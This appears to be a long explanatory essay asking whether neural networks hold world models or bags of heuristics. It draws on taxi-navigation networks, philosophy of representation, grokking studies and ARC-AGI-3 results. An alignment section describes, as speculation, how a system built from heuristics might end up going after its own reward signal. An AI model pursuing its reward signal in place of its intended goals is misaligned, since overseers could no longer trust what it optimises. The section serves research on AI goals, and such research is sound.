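| Random walks | 99.6% | 89.2% | 18.1° | 91.5% | 63.1% |

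The differences in the first column depend partly on the method. In the first network, a trained linear probe located the taxi about 92% of the time, while the averages located it only 54% of the time. But editing the activations along the probe's directions was less effective at changing the taxi's next move, so the probe may have relied on information that the network hardly uses. Size doesn't explain the differences, at least for the second network, which was as big as the random-walk network and processed more training data in total.

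The original verdict seems about right for these two networks. They have a working compass but only a poor map, and they fail as soon as detours become common. Yet they are excellent at finding short routes on ordinary journeys, so judging all three networks by their shortest paths would rank them in the wrong order.

### From "having a world model" to "world modeling"

Success at a wide range of long-term goals is good evidence that a system's choices contain information about how its world works, but not about how the system stores that information or whether any part of it stores the information separately. Failure is good evidence that something is wrong between the input and the output. It is evidence of a bad map only if someone has ruled out other explanations, such as the system using a good map badly. Some failures are more informative than others. The collapse after only a few detours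 did distinguish the networks with poor maps, as researchers confirmed when they later looked inside the networks.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas conclude that asking whether a network has a world model combines too many questions. They prefer to study its "world modeling", a set of abilities that work together: representing the environment, tracking one's position in it, knowing which moves are possible, and choosing those that lead to the goal. A network can be good at some of these and bad at others.

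The abilities also develop at different times. After 1,500 of 300,000 training steps, the researchers could read the complete set of legal moves from the smaller network's features for 87% of intersections, but could reliably locate the taxi at only 9%. Once fully trained, this network made fewer illegal moves than the large one, although its map was no better overall. It seems to have tracked the taxi's location better, perhaps because it had trained for longer.

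A drawback of the new vocabulary is that nearly every trained network will have at least one of these abilities. Even the networks trained on shortest paths do some world modeling, because they represent the direction of the destination. So anyone who says that a network models its world has to name the ability and test it. The teleportation experiment did this for position, and removing the compass did it for choosing a direction.

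## Is the difference one of kind or of degree?

The taxi networks were good at some parts of navigation and bad at others, so perhaps a network can have more or less of a world model. Philosophers have a similar debate about maps and detectors. A structural representation has internal relations that mirror relations among the things it represents, as distances on a street map mirror distances in a town. An indicator representation, or detector, stands for something because it reliably occurs when that thing is present, as a smoke alarm sounds when there is smoke. Some philosophers think the two differ in kind, and others think a detector is just a very simple map.

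This contrast is connected to the one between world models and heuristics, though not quite the same, because a detector is a state and a heuristic is a rule. Following the rule "if the alarm sounds, leave the building" requires only a detector, while planning a way out of an unfamiliar building requires something like a map.

### Taps, trees and toy cars

In *Demands on a representational theory*, the first chapter of *Representation Reconsidered*, the philosopher Ramsey (2007) drew an analogy with the history of astronomy. In Ptolemy's system, solid spheres held the stars in formation as they circled the Earth. Copernicus had the Earth turn instead, so the stars no longer needed anything to hold them in place, but he and others kept the spheres. Ramsey thinks researchers made a similar mistake when they moved from symbolic theories of the mind to neural networks. They kept calling internal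 states "representations" even when those states only responded to particular inputs, and the word came to mean little more than "a state with effects".

A tap with an infrared sensor turns the water on when someone's hands approach. Ramsey sees no reason to say that the sensor represents hands, since it does the same job as the handle on an ordinary tap. He also denies that a state must represent something just because someone chose it for how it tracks that thing. Morgan (2013) explains in *Representations gone mental* that Ramsey imagines a person who plants a tree where it will give shade at a certain time of day. This person relies on how the shadow follows the sun to keep cool, not to find out where the sun is.

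One of Ramsey's examples of a real representation is a toy car with an S-shaped groove inside it. As the car rolls forward, a rudder follows the groove and turns the wheels, so the car stays on an S-shaped road. The groove stands in for the road, and the car doesn't need a driver to interpret it.

Ramsey expected to find mostly detectors in neural networks. Morgan disagrees, partly because the distances between a trained network's patterns of activity often reflect how similar the corresponding categories are. It can also be hard to tell what a unit detects. In 1988, two researchers trained a network to infer objects' shapes from their shading. Some of its units responded to images much as the "edge detectors" in the brain do, but their role was to extract curvature.

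### Similarity as a cause of success

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, tried to say precisely what a map does that a detector doesn't. They argue that a map's similarity to its territory causes the system using it to succeed. They rely on a theory of causation under which X causes Y if, in suitable circumstances, changing only X would change Y. Here X is how similar the map is to its territory, and Y is how well the system performs.

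Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's main example is the rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain whose place cells fire when the rat is in particular places. Cells for nearby places tend to be active together, so the pattern of joint activity mirrors the layout of the surroundings. If researchers could distort this pattern, the rat should become worse at finding food in a familiar maze, and a larger distortion should do more harm. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski don't claim that more similarity is always better, since a map with every detail would be slow to use.

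Gładziejewski and Miłkowski distinguish the rat's actions from its success to answer a possible objection that its movements depend only on what is in its head, not on whether that resembles the maze. The map helps determine whether the rat turns left, but whether turning left leads to food also depends on the maze. If someone rearranged both the map and the maze in the same way, the rat would take a different route and still find the food.

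Similarity between structures is easy to find, however. In *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation*, Shea (2014) argues that it helps to determine what a representation means only if the system uses it. Vervet monkeys, for instance, have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. We could order the calls by how high off the ground these predators usually are. But the monkeys respond to each call separately and don't use the order, so Shea concludes that the set of calls is not a structural representation.

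### The frog and the thermostat

Nirshberg and Shapiro (2020), in *Structural and indicator representations*, agree with Shea about the set of calls but hold that each call is a structural representation by itself. They think maps and detectors differ only in degree, and defend this view by comparing a frog with a thermostat.

When a fly passes, certain cells in a frog fire and make it snap its tongue. If an experimenter stimulates such a cell when there is no fly, the frog still snaps. Critics of detectors conclude that the firing alone explains the snap, and that the cell's connection with flies adds nothing to the explanation. They contrast this with the metal strip in a thermostat, which bends as the room gets warmer. In their view, the strip can control the furnace because its curvature mirrors the temperature.

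Nirshberg and Shapiro point out that the same experiment works on the strip. If someone glues it to a material that holds its shape, the strip will still control the furnace, whatever the temperature. Looking at whether the action succeeds doesn't separate the two cases either. The thermostat with the glued strip fails to keep the room at the right temperature, and the frog that snaps when there is no fly catches nothing.

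They make a similar point about what a representation refers to. The frog's cell may fire at a small pellet as well as at a fly, so we can't tell from its activity alone which one it represents. In the same way, a map of Madison would also fit any other town with the same layout, and a strip's curvature might match changes in pressure as well as in temperature. To know what the representation refers to in any of these cases, we have to look at how the system uses it.

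These arguments show that detectors and maps can both explain success, and that both depend on how a system uses them. Systems may still use them in different ways.

### Ever coarser springs

Nirshberg and Shapiro's main argument for a difference in degree concerns spring scales. Imagine a spring that stretches by one centimetre for every full gram, but not for anything less. Another stretches only for every two grams, another for every four, and so on. For weights from 0 up to just under 16 grams, they can have these numbers of different lengths:

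| Grams needed for each stretch | Possible lengths |
|--|--|
| 1 | 16 |
| 2 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 2 |

The spring in the last row is a switch that detects weights of at least eight grams, but its length seems to be related to weight in the same way as in the other rows. A longer spring always means a heavier weight, although the weight can increase without stretching the spring. Mathematicians call a mapping that preserves relations in this way a homomorphism, and it can send many weights to the same length. No row seems to introduce a new kind of device, so Nirshberg and Shapiro conclude that a detector is a limiting case of a structural representation. Morgan similarly compares a car's oil light with its fuel gauge, since both are measuring instruments but the light shows fewer levels.

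Maley's *Structural Representation Is Analog Representation* describes such differences in terms of resolution. A representation has resolution r if it reflects only changes larger than r in the thing it represents. A clock whose second hand moves once a second represents the same time as a more precise clock, but at a coarser resolution.

The series of springs is fairly convincing, but a gradual reduction can still remove an ability at a definite point. A spring with 16 lengths preserves the fact that 9 grams is closer to 10 than to 3. A spring with only three lengths can still place one weight between two others. A spring with two lengths can only show that one weight is heavier than another. A detector may be the last member of the series and still be useless for tasks that depend on distance or order among several things.

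### The scrambled thermostat

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski have a better example for their side. They imagine a thermostat strip whose shape at 33 degrees is closer to its shape at 17 degrees than to its shape at 34. The thermostat can still work just as well, provided each shape switches the furnace on or off correctly, because a detector doesn't depend on the relations among its shapes. But a street map would be useless if someone scrambled the places on it.

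Nirshberg and Shapiro reply that the scrambled strip may still have the right structure for a system that can read it. In their example, the middle four cells in a four-by-four sheet of brain cells are active and represent a square. If we put the 16 cells in a single row, the active ones are in positions 6, 7, 10 and 11, which doesn't look like a square. But if later processing still treats each cell as standing for its original place in the sheet, the row represents the same square.

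This is right about the row of cells, but not every scrambled system has such a reader. Maley shows how easily we can create a match. Suppose a thermometer shows 0 degrees as 12 centimetres, 1 degree as 44 and 2 degrees as 5. If we define a new order for heights in which 12 comes before 44, and 44 before 5, the mapping preserves order. So we can always find some key that reveals a structure, just as we can always find a world model with a sufficiently complicated probe. The key matters only if the system itself uses it.

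We can sometimes measure this. Suppose a strip takes a different shape at each whole degree from 1 to 30, and the furnace should be on at 18 degrees or below. We arrange the shapes from least to most curved and count how often the switch has to change between "on" and "off" along the row.

- With an ordinary strip, it changes once.
- If someone scrambles the shapes only within blocks of five degrees, so that 16 to 20 appear in the order 17, 20, 16, 19, 18, it changes five times.
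- If someone scrambles all 30 at random, it changes about 14 times on average (2 × 18 × 12 / 30).

All three thermostats would keep the room equally warm. The ordinary one needs a single cut-off, the fully scrambled one needs something close to a list of temperatures, and the partly scrambled one is in between. If we raised the setting to 20 degrees, the partly scrambled one would also need only a single cut-off, because its blocks are still in the right order. In effect, it has a usable structure with a resolution of five degrees and a list for anything finer. Whether a system uses structure can therefore also be a matter of degree, but the ordinary strip and the fully scrambled one are still very different.

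### Representations that run by themselves

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski also distinguish maps from detectors by what controls them. They describe two people crossing a city. One knows the route by heart and turns left at the church and right at the second crossing. The other has never been there and follows satellite navigation. The first person only has to react to landmarks, but the second relies on a stored map, which can also be used to plan a journey for next week or compare routes that nobody will take. Similarly, a rat's place cells can fire in sequences that correspond to routes while the rat is asleep or apparently planning where to go.

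Four years earlier, Morgan considered a similar requirement, that a structural representation must be usable without a direct connection to the thing it represents. He pointed out that this would exclude some standard examples. The groove in Ramsey's toy car, for example, works only while the car is moving, so the car can't use it to plan. Morgan suspects that maps and detectors seem so different because people are thinking of mental models, which we can consult with our eyes closed.

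Morgan's own example is the circadian clock, a biochemical mechanism that regulates daily activities in animals and plants. Its cycle lasts roughly 24 hours, and daylight keeps it in step with the Earth's rotation. The clock mirrors the cycle of day and night, as a structural representation should, and reliably responds to it, as a detector should. In the Somalian cavefish, which has evolved in darkness for millions of years, a similar mechanism has a period of 47 hours. It still helps regulate the fish's metabolism, but it doesn't track anything outside the fish, so he says it represents nothing.

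A plant's circadian clock is a borderline case. It keeps going between daylight signals, so it isn't purely reactive. But the plant presumably can't run the clock forward to find out what tomorrow will be like.

Some of the disagreement comes from the term "structural representation", which philosophers use for at least four different things, according to Facchin's *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics*. One is a map, a single object whose parts are arranged like the parts of what it represents. Another is a simulation, in which changes from one internal state to the next mirror changes in the world. Facchin's example is a shop's computer that can calculate the remaining stock as s − i, where s stands for the stock and i for what the shop has sold. A map of the shop could show where everything is without showing how sales reduce the stock, so someone could find one type of structure in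 a network and not the other.

Even Morgan accepts that detectors and richer structural representations differ in degree. He compares the difference to baldness, which is real although it has no sharp boundary. But he thinks the distinction doesn't matter for deciding what counts as a representation, because a simple representation is still a representation. People who study networks, however, usually want to know what a network can do with its representation.

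### Language models

The question of use is especially difficult for language models. The philosopher Williams (2026), in the journal *Mind & Language*, accepts that a match between a model's internal structure and the world could give the model's states meanings that concern the world, but only if the match helps explain why the model succeeds at some task. A model trained only on text seems to have only tasks that involve text, so its success might depend on a match with patterns in the text rather than with the things the text describes.

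For example, suppose a language model arranges its representations of cities roughly as the cities lie on a globe. As we saw earlier, counts of which words occur together already contain much of this information. If changing one city's position in the model changed its answers about distances, directions and time zones, that would be evidence that the model uses the arrangement. The model would then be doing more with its representation of each city than a set of separate city detectors could.

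### Maps, orreries and simulators

Some AI researchers rank models by the questions they can answer. Mitchell borrowed one such ranking from Jacob Andreas's 2024 essay *Language Models, World Models, and Human Model-Building*, which distinguishes maps, orreries and simulators. A map of the solar system shows where the planets are. An orrery can also show where they will be. A simulator lets us change the system itself, for instance by adding a planet, and find out what would happen. Li and colleagues describe their definition of a world model as a precise version of the map type.

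The three types differ in which questions we can use them to answer. "Where is Mars?" is about the present, "Where will Mars be in March?" is about change, and "Where would Mars be if the Sun were twice as heavy?" is about a situation that will never occur. If a model can't represent time, we can't use it to answer the second question even badly, however detailed the model is.

But models of the same type also differ in degree. A crude simulator might place Mars less accurately than a good map does, even though the simulator can be used to answer more kinds of question. So it doesn't make sense to rank all models on a single scale, and a researcher who reports that a network has "a better world model" should say whether the model can be used to answer more kinds of question or to answer the same ones more accurately.

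### From observed to inferred variables

Thane Ruthenis's *Convergence Towards World-Models* describes how a system that starts with simple rules might gradually acquire a world model. In this account, the environment is a set of variables that influence one another from moment to moment. The system observes some of them, controls others, and receives a score that may depend on variables it doesn't observe. A heuristic checks whether certain variables meet a condition and, if they don't, recommends an action.

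At first, the rules can depend only on what the system observes. For example, a controller that heats a room with a boiler and long pipes could read a thermometer in the room and use the rule "if the room is cold, turn on the boiler". But the heat may take half an hour to arrive, and by then the controller will have heated far too much water. It would work better if it estimated the temperature of the pipes from how long the boiler had been on. It could then use the rule "if the room is cold but the pipes are hot, leave the boiler off". This is still an if-then rule, but one of its conditions concerns something that no sensor measures.

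Ruthenis expects the model to grow outwards from the observed variables to their causes and effects, then to the causes and effects of those, and so on. If many steps separate an action from the score, many variables affect which action is best, so a larger model is more useful. A larger model also makes many more rules possible. With two observed variables, a rule can depend on any of four sets of variables (including the empty set), and adding six inferred variables raises that number to 256.

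The part of a rule that chooses the action can also become more sophisticated. It might always give the same response, look up the response in a table, or search the model for actions that would achieve a given result. Ruthenis calls all of these heuristics, including the ones that plan, but still distinguishes rules that use only observations from rules that use an inferred state. This is close to the distinction between a bag of heuristics and a world model.

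Ruthenis argues from a simplified mathematical setting, reports no experiments, and assumes that the system has some way to identify which rules contributed to a good score. Even then, an old rule that controls something that usually accompanies a high score may have so much influence that a better rule never replaces it.

### A sudden jump and a gradual change

Neural networks sometimes seem to switch suddenly from memorizing examples to using a general rule. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues (2023) studied what happens inside a network during this switch. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers on a circle with 113 positions, so that 60 + 70 gives 17. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon learned these almost perfectly but did very badly on the rest. Much later, it suddenly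 began to get the rest right too, which is called grokking.

By then, the network had learned to add numbers as angles, much like the larger language models described earlier. It gave each possible answer c a score that was approximately

score(c) = Σ α_k cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

Here a and b are the numbers to add, and the sum runs over five frequencies k, each with its own weight α_k. Every cosine equals 1 when c is the right answer, and at least one is below 1 when c is wrong, so any wrong answer has a lower total.

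Once the researchers understood this method, they could look for it in earlier versions of the network. They used one measure to find out how well the network would do with only the five frequencies, and another to find out how well it would do on its training pairs without them. The first tracks the general method, and the second tracks how much the network relies on memory. They identified three phases:

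| Passes through the training data | Name of phase | Performance on new pairs | Inside the network |
|--|--|--|--|
| 0–1,400 | Memorization | Poor | The network memorizes its training pairs |
| 1,400–9,400 | Circuit formation | Still poor | The general method gradually develops and the network relies less on memory |
| 9,400–14,000 | Cleanup | Suddenly improves | The network loses what remains of the memorized answers |

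Most of the change therefore happened before it showed in the network's answers. A gradual change can have a sudden effect. Suppose the general method adds points to the right answer's score, while leftovers from memorization add five points to a wrong one. The network's answer stays wrong as the method's contribution rises from one point to four, and becomes right once it passes five. If this happens for most new pairs at about the same time, accuracy jumps.

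However, the total size of the network's weights fell sharply during cleanup, because the training procedure penalized large weights and the general method could solve the task with smaller ones than memorization needed. The researchers also chose their measures after they knew how the final network worked, so the study doesn't show that we could recognize an unknown method while it was still developing.

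Later work found that the change can stop halfway or reverse. Vikrant Varma, Rohin Shah and colleagues (2023) argued in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that memorization becomes less efficient with every additional training example, while a general method stays equally efficient. Training should therefore favour the general method only if there is enough data. As they predicted, some networks trained on an intermediate amount of data improved late in training, but only to partial accuracy on new examples. Networks that had already learned to generalize went back to doing badly on new examples when they were trained further on much less data.

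The general method may come in several versions. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Ziqian Zhong, Ziming Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that small changes in a network's design could lead it to a different way of adding, and that some networks used more than one way in parallel. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (Gavin McCracken and colleagues, 2025) argued that these methods are all versions of one more abstract algorithm. So the number of kinds of mechanism we count depends partly on how much detail we include when describing them.

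### Four things that "a matter of degree" can mean

Someone who says that world models and heuristics differ only in degree might be making any of these claims:

1. There are borderline cases.
2. The features that make something a world model can vary independently.
3. One system can combine a world model with heuristics.
4. The contrast is empty.

It's true that some cases are borderline, since we have no obvious way to classify a circadian clock or a thermostat with a partly scrambled strip. But other cases can still be clear, just as some people are clearly bald even though others are hard to classify.

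The relevant features also vary independently. The fully scrambled strip distinguishes 30 temperatures but has no useful order. A spring with four lengths makes far fewer distinctions, but they are in the right order. A circadian clock can run for a while without any input, but it tracks only one thing. We may have no good reason to rank any of these above the others, but a navigation system is more like a world model than all three because it makes many distinctions, uses the relations among them and can plan journeys in advance.

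Many real systems are mixtures. A navigation system combines a stored map with a receiver that reacts to satellite signals. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski think brains may work similarly, with an internal model that predicts what the senses will register and detectors that help correct its errors. Li and colleagues allow for such mixtures in neural networks and regard a probe that does much better than chance, but far from perfectly, as reasonable evidence for a partial world model. But calling something a mixture assumes we can tell its ingredients apart. Halfway through training, the network that added on a circle contained both memorized answers and a developing general method, and the researchers could measure each separately.

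Even so, the contrast isn't empty, because we would lose something by ignoring it, as the same network shows. After 1,400 passes through the training data and after 14,000, it had the same architecture, was made of the same simple parts and gave almost perfect answers to the sums it had trained on. But if 60 + 70 (modulo 113) was not one of those sums, the later version would almost certainly give the correct answer, 17, and the earlier one almost certainly would not.

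## What hangs on the distinction?

Anyone relying on that network's sums would want to know which version they had. People have likewise used the general contrast between world models and heuristics to predict whether a system will cope with new situations, to decide how to study it, to forecast how AI will develop and what goals it might acquire, and to judge whether a machine understands anything. But the answer in each case may depend on a more specific fact about the system, and then the label "world model" or "heuristics" could mislead us.

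### Queens, pawns and closed streets

The usual complaint about heuristics is that they are brittle: they work in familiar situations and fail in new ones. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell grants that today's language models are much less brittle than earlier networks, but suspects that they still fail in novel situations because they rely on even larger bags of heuristics. Quanta Magazine gives robustness as the reason to want a world model. Its example comes from the research on Manhattan taxi routes, where randomly blocking just 1% of the streets ruined a network's directions.

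In his 2025 essay *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus went further and argued that language models have no world models, by which he means persistent, stable and updatable representations of some part of the world. His main evidence comes from chess. When he asked ChatGPT whether a queen can jump over a knight, it correctly said no and explained why, but in a game that a reader sent him, it tried to make that move. OpenAI's o3 also made illegal moves, once trying to move a pawn that was shielding its own king. Marcus points out that a system can copy opening moves from its training data. By the middle of the game there are billions of possible positions, and the models he discusses often lost track of the game at that stage.

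These failures show that whatever the models had learned about chess was too narrow or too unreliable, but not that the models had no representation of the board. People who play chess blindfold also sometimes attempt illegal moves because they forget where a piece is. One of the taxi networks had an accurate map and still made mistakes when it lost track of the taxi.

A system made of local rules isn't necessarily brittle. Conway's rule for the Game of Life is local, and it never fails. Having a model doesn't guarantee reliability either. An orrery is a model by almost anyone's standard, but we can't use it to predict where a newly discovered comet will be. To predict whether a system will fail in a new situation, we need to know how far its rules or model still hold there.

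### Games without instructions

A test released in March 2026 seems well suited to checking this. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a collection of small games played on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. Players get no instructions and aren't told what counts as winning, so they have to discover the rules by acting. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine what players learned in the earlier ones. A system's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

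The designers also tried to keep experience with one game from helping much in another. They asked whether a single program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. If it could, the games were probably too similar. This is a practical use of description length, because a short joint program is a sign that the games share rules.

Human testers could solve every game, while the leading AI models scored below 1%. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey from the same month, says such results suggest fundamental gaps in language models' ability to explore and adapt. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined recordings of two models that had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. In one common failure, which it calls "True Local Effect, False World Model", a model worked out what an action had done but couldn't turn this into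 a rule for the whole game. Models also mistook games for others they knew from training, or solved a level without learning anything they could use on the next one. These failures closely fit the description of brittle heuristics.

Then the scores rose quickly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September results, and Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that a later version achieved a perfect score with a special setup.

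| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Setup that preserves the model's reasoning |
|--|--|--|--|
| March | Leading models | Below 1% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Whatever was missing in March, this model can learn unfamiliar games quickly. But the scores don't show how it learns them, so we can't conclude from the scores that the earlier models ran on heuristics and the later ones have world models.

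A low score can have a mundane cause. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported an experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol. One setting let the model keep its earlier reasoning from move to move, and the other condensed long histories so that they still fitted into its memory. No leading model had got past the first level of one of the games with the official setup, but Sol completed all six levels with the new settings. The model was the same, so its official score had partly measured how much it was allowed to remember.

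High scores are ambiguous for a different reason. *ARC-AGI-3* explains how a developer could do well on the coloured-grid puzzles of the earlier ARC tests. A model invents similar puzzles, solves them, checks the solutions and trains on its successful reasoning. After millions of repetitions, almost any test puzzle resembles one it has already solved, so it hardly needs to adapt. The Foundation suspects that something like this happened, intentionally or not. In one check, Google's Gemini 3 referred to green as 3, the code ARC puzzles use for that colour, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the code. Hidden test puzzles that differ from all the public ones make this shortcut harder, but we can't tell from a score whether a model used it.

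Astra's notes are more informative than its scores. According to ARC Prize, the model turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic world models, writing the mechanics as logical rules and inventing its own shorthand to track the state and to plan. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, quotes an example in which the notes recorded the current level, which way a hub was facing and the lengths of several mechanisms, and matched each operation to a control. Marcus, who had campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, called this "extraordinarily vindicating". He added that we don't know how robust the ability is, or much about how the system works.

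These notes come close to the symbolic reasoning that Craik described in 1943. But the symbols are in the notes, and the network that reads and writes them could still consist of many separate rules of thumb. We could test whether Astra relies on the notes by changing one of the recorded lengths and checking whether its plan changes to match.

### When is an explanation finished?

Researchers who want to explain a network have to decide whether to look for a few state variables or catalogue thousands of rules. A complete explanation based on state variables has to include what the variables are, how each one changes and how the output depends on them. In Othello, these are the contents of the 64 squares, the rule for flipping discs and the rule for legal moves. We can check the explanation on new games and on boards we have edited.

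A catalogue of rules can be complete at several levels. It might contain every rule that contributed to one output, every rule a network uses for one task, or every rule in the network and how they combine. The smallest catalogue may be enough to explain why a model gave a particular answer, but it may not help us predict its next answer.

Which approach works better depends on the mechanism, and Beckmann and Queloz describe two that differ greatly in this respect. One is the induction head, a pair of attention heads that continues repeated sequences. Suppose a text mentions Michael Jordan and "Michael" appears again later. A head in an early layer has already marked "Jordan" as the token that came after "Michael". When the network reaches the second "Michael", a head in a later layer attends to the token with that mark and raises the score of "Jordan". The same procedure works for "Marie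 Curie" or a string of random tokens, so a description of a few lines covers all of them.

Recalling facts is different. When Claude 3.5 completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", at least two pathways contribute. One responds to words such as "plays" and "sport" and promotes sports in general. The other responds to the name, promotes basketball and suppresses the alternatives. Understanding the second pathway doesn't tell us which sport any other athlete plays. We would need an entry for each person, although the entries may all work the same way.

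One network can contain both a world model and a bag of heuristics, so calling the whole network one or the other doesn't help researchers decide what to look for. Knowing how many inputs each component is useful for would help more. Beckmann and Queloz report a 2025 study by Merullo and colleagues that estimated this from how much a model's average error over many inputs rises when its weights change slightly. The average rises noticeably if the weights are useful for many inputs, but hardly at all if they matter for only a few. Removing weights that matter for only a few inputs made models much worse at reciting memorized text and answering factual questions from memory, but the models largely kept their ability to reason logically and to answer questions about a text they were given.

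### Jumps and uneven progress

The idea that networks contain only heuristics has also led to forecasts. If systems improve by acquiring one heuristic after another, we have less reason to expect sudden jumps in what they can do. We should instead expect them to be very good at some things and still bad at others.

ARC-AGI-3 scores rose from almost nothing to more than 60% in six months, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the first forecast. Gradual changes can produce a sudden jump in a score, as they did in the network that learned to add on a circle. Suppose a level requires ten correct inferences in a row. A model that gets each inference right 60% of the time will complete the level on 0.6% of attempts, while one that gets each right 95% of the time will complete it on 60% of attempts. So even if heuristics accumulate gradually, predicting what people will observe requires another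 premise. World models can also develop gradually, because a system can learn a map street by street.

The forecast of uneven progress has held up better, but the unevenness has another possible explanation. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, current reasoning models can automate work in a domain if they have enough knowledge of it and there is an exact way to check their answers during training. Programming meets both conditions, but many other kinds of work don't. Marcus likewise expects Astra to do best where answers can be verified. These conditions would make progress uneven whatever the models had inside them, since even a system that builds excellent world models needs data and feedback to build them from. The jobs AI learns next will probably be ones where a computer can check the results.

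### Many tendencies or one objective

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, want to know what form a system's goals take. According to shard theory, training produces many separate tendencies, each active in situations like those that reinforced it. This description seems to fit a system made of heuristics. Such a system wouldn't pursue one objective everywhere, so it might be helpful in one setting and do something different in another.

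In *Convergence Towards World-Models*, Ruthenis describes how heuristics might come to depend on inferred variables. Ruthenis suspects that these heuristics are the same things as shards, but also explains how they could end up serving a single objective. The heuristics that plan all have to search the world model, and a good search procedure works for any goal, so they can save memory by sharing one.

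A household robot might have the rules "if the battery is low, get to the charger" and "if the floor is dirty, get it clean". Both pass their goals to the same planner. The robot is still running on heuristics in Ruthenis's sense, but if a chair blocks the way to the charger, it can work out that it should move the chair, even if no rule mentions chairs.

Ruthenis thinks such a system could develop in several ways:

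- It might keep pursuing a mixture of goals, perhaps inconsistently, as different heuristics take control.
- It might work out a weighted average of its goals and pursue that consistently.
- If the heuristics have separate planners, the one with the best planner might gradually take over from the rest. Ruthenis considers this relatively unlikely.
- If better heuristics always replaced worse ones, the system might end up going after its own reward signal.

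All of this is speculative, but it means we can't conclude that a system has no overall objective just because it is made of heuristics. We would need to know whether its tendencies share a planner and what happens when they conflict. The common-cause test could help us detect a shared planner. If disabling one component makes the robot worse at reaching the charger, cleaning the floor and everything else that requires several steps, the component is probably part of a shared planner. To study conflicts, we could let the battery run low while the floor is dirty, in many different rooms, and see whether the robot always chooses the same goal.

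### Concepts, facts and principles

Whether a network understands anything depends partly on what "understand" means. Beckmann and Queloz take understanding to involve grasping connections, and they distinguish three tiers. Conceptual understanding connects the different ways in which one thing can appear. A language model has it if the same feature activates for pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and for descriptions of it in many languages. State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts, which may be fixed, such as that Marie Curie was a physicist, or may keep changing, such as the positions of the pieces on an Othello board. Principled understanding replaces many facts with a procedure that generates them, as in the network that learned to add on a circle.

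World models in Li and colleagues' sense belong mainly to the middle tier, so a network can have one without having found the principles behind the facts it tracks. Beckmann and Queloz also distinguish understanding acquired in training from the ability to discover a new principle while working on a problem. The ARC tests were designed to measure that ability.

A single network can run mechanisms of very different quality at the same time, so the tiers don't sort networks into groups. In one case that Beckmann and Queloz discuss, researchers found a circuit that correctly processed the logical form of arguments, but other mechanisms that responded to the content could outweigh it. The model was more willing to conclude from other premises that all apples are fruits than to conclude that some apples are institutions from the premises that all apples are vegetations and all vegetations are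 institutions. Both arguments are valid, assuming that apples exist.

It seems wrong to say that this model doesn't understand the argument about institutions at all, since one of its circuits handles it correctly. But we can't rely on that circuit to determine the answer. Beckmann and Queloz compare a language model to a huge committee whose members vary widely in expertise and mostly work alone. Even when a model succeeds broadly, we can't tell from its success whether a few unifying principles or many shallow heuristics produced it, so they don't think that success justifies the trust we would give a person with the same record.

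People use shortcuts too, and they are also more reluctant to accept a valid argument when its conclusion is absurd. Beckmann and Queloz reply that people can override their heuristics and look for simpler explanations that cover more cases. Mitchell guesses that we do this partly because our working memory is small, we think slowly and our surroundings keep changing, so we can't rely on an enormous number of specific rules. A language model has room for far more of these rules, and training puts little pressure on it to discard shortcuts.

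### Why the domino never falls

*Beyond World Models* argues that even an accurate world model can fall short of human understanding. It borrows a thought experiment from Douglas Hofstadter, who imagined a computer built from dominoes that spring back up shortly after they fall. Chains of dominoes branch, join and run in loops to test whether a number is prime. To test 641, someone places 641 dominoes in a row at the input and tips over the first one. Dominoes then fall along one path if the machine finds a divisor and along another if it finds none.

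Suppose someone points to a domino on the divisor path and asks why it never falls. Using a world model that tracks every domino, we can answer that none of its neighbours fell either. We can explain the neighbours the same way, but only by citing more dominoes. A much better answer is that 641 is prime, which isn't a fact about any domino.

The example is persuasive. The better answer, that the machine tests for primes, lets someone predict which path will fall for 643, which is prime, and for 645, which is divisible by 5, without following the dominoes. Someone who only tracks dominoes has to simulate the whole process each time. But tracking the dominoes helps when the machine is broken. If we disabled the loop that tests for division by 3, the machine would report that 9 is prime. Someone who tracked the dominoes could foresee this error, but someone who knew only what the machine is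 for would not.

A defender of world models might suggest including "641 is prime" among the states the model tracks. *Beyond World Models* replies that this would make the theory impossible to refute, because we could add an abstract state for anything someone understands. The understanding would be in the added states, and the idea of a world model wouldn't explain it. This is a fair objection to adding states after the fact, and it resembles the objection to an unlimited bag of heuristics. However, we can test the claim that a particular network represents primality. If we find the variable that encodes it and change it from "prime" to "not prime", the network should predict that dominoes will fall along the other path.

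### Questions, costs and distance

Someone who thinks the distinction is empty could fairly point out that we hardly needed it in any of these cases. *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* ends with questions that are more useful than the label: what the system should be able to answer, how easily it can get the answers, and how far it can adapt to new situations.

We can partly answer these questions for GPT-6 Astra. It can work out the rules and the aim of an unfamiliar game. In ARC Prize's tests with the standard setup, Astra scored 62.7% for about $26,000 when it used the most reasoning per move. With a medium amount, it scored only 38.6% and cost more, about $48,000, because it needed many more actions. The games had fixed rules and a definite way to win, so these results can't settle whether Marcus is right to expect many more problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

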